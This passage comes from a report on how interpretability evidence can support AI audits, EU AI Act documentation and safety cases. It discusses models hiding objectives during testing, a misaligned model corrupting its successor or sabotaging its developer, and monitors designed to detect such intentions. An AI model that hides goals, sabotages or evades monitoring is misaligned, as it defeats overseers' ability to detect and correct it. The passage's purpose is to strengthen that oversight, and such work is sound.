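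The trend makes internal tools more necessary but not more accurate, and it removes one way of checking them. On the blackmail test, the researchers knew the NLA had missed something only because the model had written it down.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In the team's December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. Nanda argues that researchers should measure progress on tasks with an objective score and a clear connection to a safety goal. This would help with certification, because testing a tool on scored tasks gives it an error rate, at least for those tasks.

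OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, divides the problem differently, into three methods of fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. These categories depend on when and why someone examines a model. Evidence from a model's internals can contribute to any of them, as the activation probes already do for monitoring. OpenAI has also begun to host outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November.

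In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Cammarata argues that the retreat from full understanding is premature, and that the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters can now be understood, but calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still have to show how the neurons combine to produce behaviour, and interpretations that look easy can be wrong.

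The disagreement affects what interpretability may one day be able to certify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once described the hope that looking inside models would let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Both goals involve claims about everything a model contains. A team that investigates one incident at a time can find and fix real problems, but it would need something much closer to full understanding to certify that no others remain.

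## Relying on the results in audits and regulation

Regulators, customers and developers have to make decisions about models with the evidence they have. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, which may include some interpretability results. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

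### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. Point 2(b) requires the system's design specifications, including its general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers (the organisations that use it) interpret its outputs.

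According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, Article 86(1) lets an affected person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. It covers most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

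A bank that refuses a loan might explain, without describing the model's internals, that the system produced a risk score, that an employee reviewed it, and that existing debts were the main reason. If the bank chose that reason from SHAP scores, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that the applicant still wouldn't know whether paying off some debt would have helped.

These provisions require a description or an explanation. They do not list interpretability evidence as proof that a system is safe, or specify how faithful an explanation must be. Point 2(g) of Annex IV comes closer to requiring proof, since it covers test procedures, measures of accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. A provider could include a claim about a circuit under point 2(b), but that point does not require the claim to meet a standard like Mahale's filing criterion.

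The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties without changing the wording of these provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps).

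The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the right it grants may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### The gap between evidence and access

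In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments now expect evidence for claims that behavioural tests can't verify, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Their main reason is that a model hiding an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one. They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

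They describe the problem as an audit gap. They rank access in five levels: querying the model, reading documents about it, seeing some of its internals, having the full weights and training data, and inspecting it with the authority of a state. For a law or guideline $i$, let $A_i$ be the level that its accepted evidence assumes, and $V_i$ the highest level that independent verifiers can routinely get. There is a gap when

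$$V_i < A_i.$$

Seth and Sankarapu looked at 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concluded that none avoids the gap for all its claims. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

Seth and Sankarapu's treatment of California's SB-53 doesn't quite fit this definition. The law requires developers to report on catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu say it accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence. That evidence assumes very little access, so $A_i$ is low. They still give the law their worst rating, because such evidence can't establish the claims they think the law presumes. This criticism is reasonable, but it is about evidence that is too weak for the claim, and better access for verifiers would not fix that if the law still accepted self-reports.

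The AI Act amendment, which came two months after the paper, may narrow the gap in Europe. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can now order companies to provide access and explanations, and can appoint outside experts. The text doesn't specify whether access includes weights and activations.

### Testing the proposed white-box evidence

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with bioweapons" with three kinds of internal evidence:

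- a probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 (the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one)
- a patching result that identifies components whose ablation lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the probe direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

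An independent verifier would repeat the analyses within a fixed computing budget, on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is already feasible for probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for full patching on models above 405 billion.

Seth and Sankarapu's threshold for probes, an AUROC of 0.95, does not guarantee the performance they base it on. The deception probes tested by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the scores for deceptive and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe that just meets the threshold catches only 50% of deceptive answers at the same false alarm rate.

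A model passes the comparison with its version before safety training by showing any difference above zero, which noise alone would produce about half the time. A sound model could also fail, because it may well have learned to recognise questions about bioweapons before safety training.

The verifier would also run the developer's own code. This can catch errors and invented results, but it can't show whether a finding depends on the developer's choice of settings. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence will make up for the weaknesses of each, which is plausible only if the errors in each kind have different causes.

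The biggest difficulty is that the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as claims about refusal. This excludes the claims that motivate the pilot, such as the absence of a hidden objective. The verifier would have to try the three kinds of evidence on models with planted hidden objectives to find out whether the evidence helps detect them. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if such evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. White-box tools added almost nothing on average in AuditBench, but AuditBench did not test this combination of evidence.

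They argue convincingly against relying on behavioural tests to support claims that a model lacks some property. It doesn't follow that internal evidence can establish those claims, and they accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to do so on its own.

### Risks that arise before the final version

Even a perfect examination of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and in that time a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that can't be checked by examining the weights, such as whether monitors cover every use of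 the model.

Apollo, an organisation that tests models for scheming, therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it would do some of the work itself, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also recommends such assessments, with detailed reports published by the evaluators at least every quarter.

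Embedded evaluators could also make interpretability tools more useful. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally did worse without the version of the model from before the quirk was planted, and an evaluator inside the company might be able to get that version.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

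1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The third claim is the hardest to support because it covers everything the model did inside the company. A clean record supports it only as far as the monitoring was complete and sensitive, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

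Apollo Research announced in November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining these four areas. Apollo may publicly describe the limits of its access, which outsiders will need to know to interpret a clean report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with assessors but says they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

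### A safety case that relies on internal features

A safety case connects this kind of evidence to a decision. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

Some safety cases don't need to establish a model's goals. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarised in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), argues that a misaligned model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. The argument holds if the model lacks either ability. The evidence comes from behavioural tests on stand-in tasks. As models improve, they may acquire both abilities, and a developer would then need a different argument.

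Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, outlined one that uses interpretability. ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a level of capability that requires stricter safeguards. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A model that plans to sabotage its developer represents that intention in its activations.
2. Researchers train a dictionary on the activations and identify the features for such intentions, which the sketch calls features of high concern.
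3. The developer monitors these features whenever the model runs, inside the company or for customers.
4. If they activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
5. If the model is still in use, it has therefore rarely or never formed such an intention.

Goldowsky-Dill questions the second step in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*. The features must almost never activate in harmless use, or the developer would have to withdraw a sound model. But researchers usually label a feature by looking at examples that activate it, and these features would have hardly any.

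Later experiments strengthen this objection. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAEs missed nearly all the rare features. Researchers could train copies of the model to plan sabotage and see which features activate, but an intention to sabotage that arose naturally might activate different ones.

Missed features would also weaken the fourth step. Suppose the monitor recognises one harmful plan in ten, and the developer withdraws the model at the sixth alarm. On average, the model would form about 60 harmful plans by then. Grosse acknowledges in the post that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage. The interpretability sketch is still useful because it shows that a developer would have to measure how often the monitor misses a harmful plan.

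A complete safety case also takes long enough to produce that a developer could replace the model in the meantime. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that Anthropic's pilot for Claude Opus 4 took six months, required information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophe in 60 pages.

### When a result lapses

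An evaluation result applies to particular weights and inputs. Developers and customers often change one or both.

| Change | What is different | What the evaluator has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The weights, and so the activations | Error rates of probes and dictionaries, and any ablation results |
| Compression by rounding the weights | The weights, usually by small amounts | The same checks, even if the answers look unchanged |
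| Compression by training a smaller model on the original's answers | The entire network | The whole evaluation |
| New tools or a longer context | The inputs, and what the model can do with its outputs | Tests on inputs that include tool results or long histories |
| New users, topics or languages | The inputs | Tests on a sample of the new inputs |

An old probe still produces a score after the model is fine-tuned, so the user gets no warning that the probe's error rates no longer apply. Some results are easier to update than others. For a compact proof, the evaluator only has to rerun the program.

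The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advises considering new tests after developers add tools, fine-tune a model for a particular field or lengthen its context window. It also advises considering them after developments outside the company, since third parties may find new ways to draw out a model's abilities. A conclusion about what the model can't do may then no longer hold, even though its weights haven't changed.

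The AI Act partly addresses this. Annex IV requires the documentation to identify the system's version and describe relevant changes over its lifetime. However, the amended Act applies to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. Brief fine-tuning might not count as a significant change but could still make a probe unreliable.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluations tied to a fixed model version. It records findings about a model's internals together with the version tested and the type of intervention. A measurement of a model's internals also becomes less useful as a test if developers train the model to produce the result they want.

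### A worked certificate

Suppose a lender buys a language model to assess loan applications and worries that it secretly favours people who work for certain employers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that such customers could include a safety case for the model in their own safety case, but that developers don't currently supply one. The lender therefore hires an evaluator, who has access to the weights.

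The evaluator trains 40 copies of the model to favour different employers, some strongly and some weakly, and 40 more on similar data without the preference. An auditor who doesn't know which copies are which finds the preference in 24 of the first group and wrongly reports one in 4 of the second. The auditor then examines the real model and finds nothing. These numbers are invented, but the 60% sensitivity is close to that of the best tool in AuditBench.

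| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The audit found no hidden preference based on an applicant's employer |
| Version | One file of weights, identified by a digital fingerprint, with a fixed system prompt and no tools |
| Inputs | English applications for personal loans, sampled at random from the lender's records for January to June 2026 |
| Method | An AI agent that can question the model and read SAE features, with a person checking every preference it reports |
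| Sensitivity | 24 of 40 planted preferences, or 60% (95% lower limit 46%) |
| False alarm rate | 4 of 40 copies without one, or 10% (95% upper limit 21%) |
| Exclusions | Preferences based on anything else, preferences that need a secret trigger, the accuracy of loan decisions, and any version or use not listed above |

The claim is deliberately limited to what the audit found. To judge whether the model has such a preference, the lender also needs an estimate of how likely the preference was before the audit. If that estimate was 10%, the clean result lowers it to 4.7%, or to 7.1% with the pessimistic limits for both error rates. Both figures assume that a natural preference would be as easy to find as the planted ones.

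If the lender suspects that a particular employer's name affects the model's decisions, it can skip the audit, change that name on a sample of applications and compare the decisions.

The AI Act sets no probability below which a lender may use the model, so the person who approves it has to decide whether 4.7% or 7.1% is low enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that decision-makers also write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. This lender's first entry would be that it doesn't know whether a real preference would resemble the 40 the evaluator planted.
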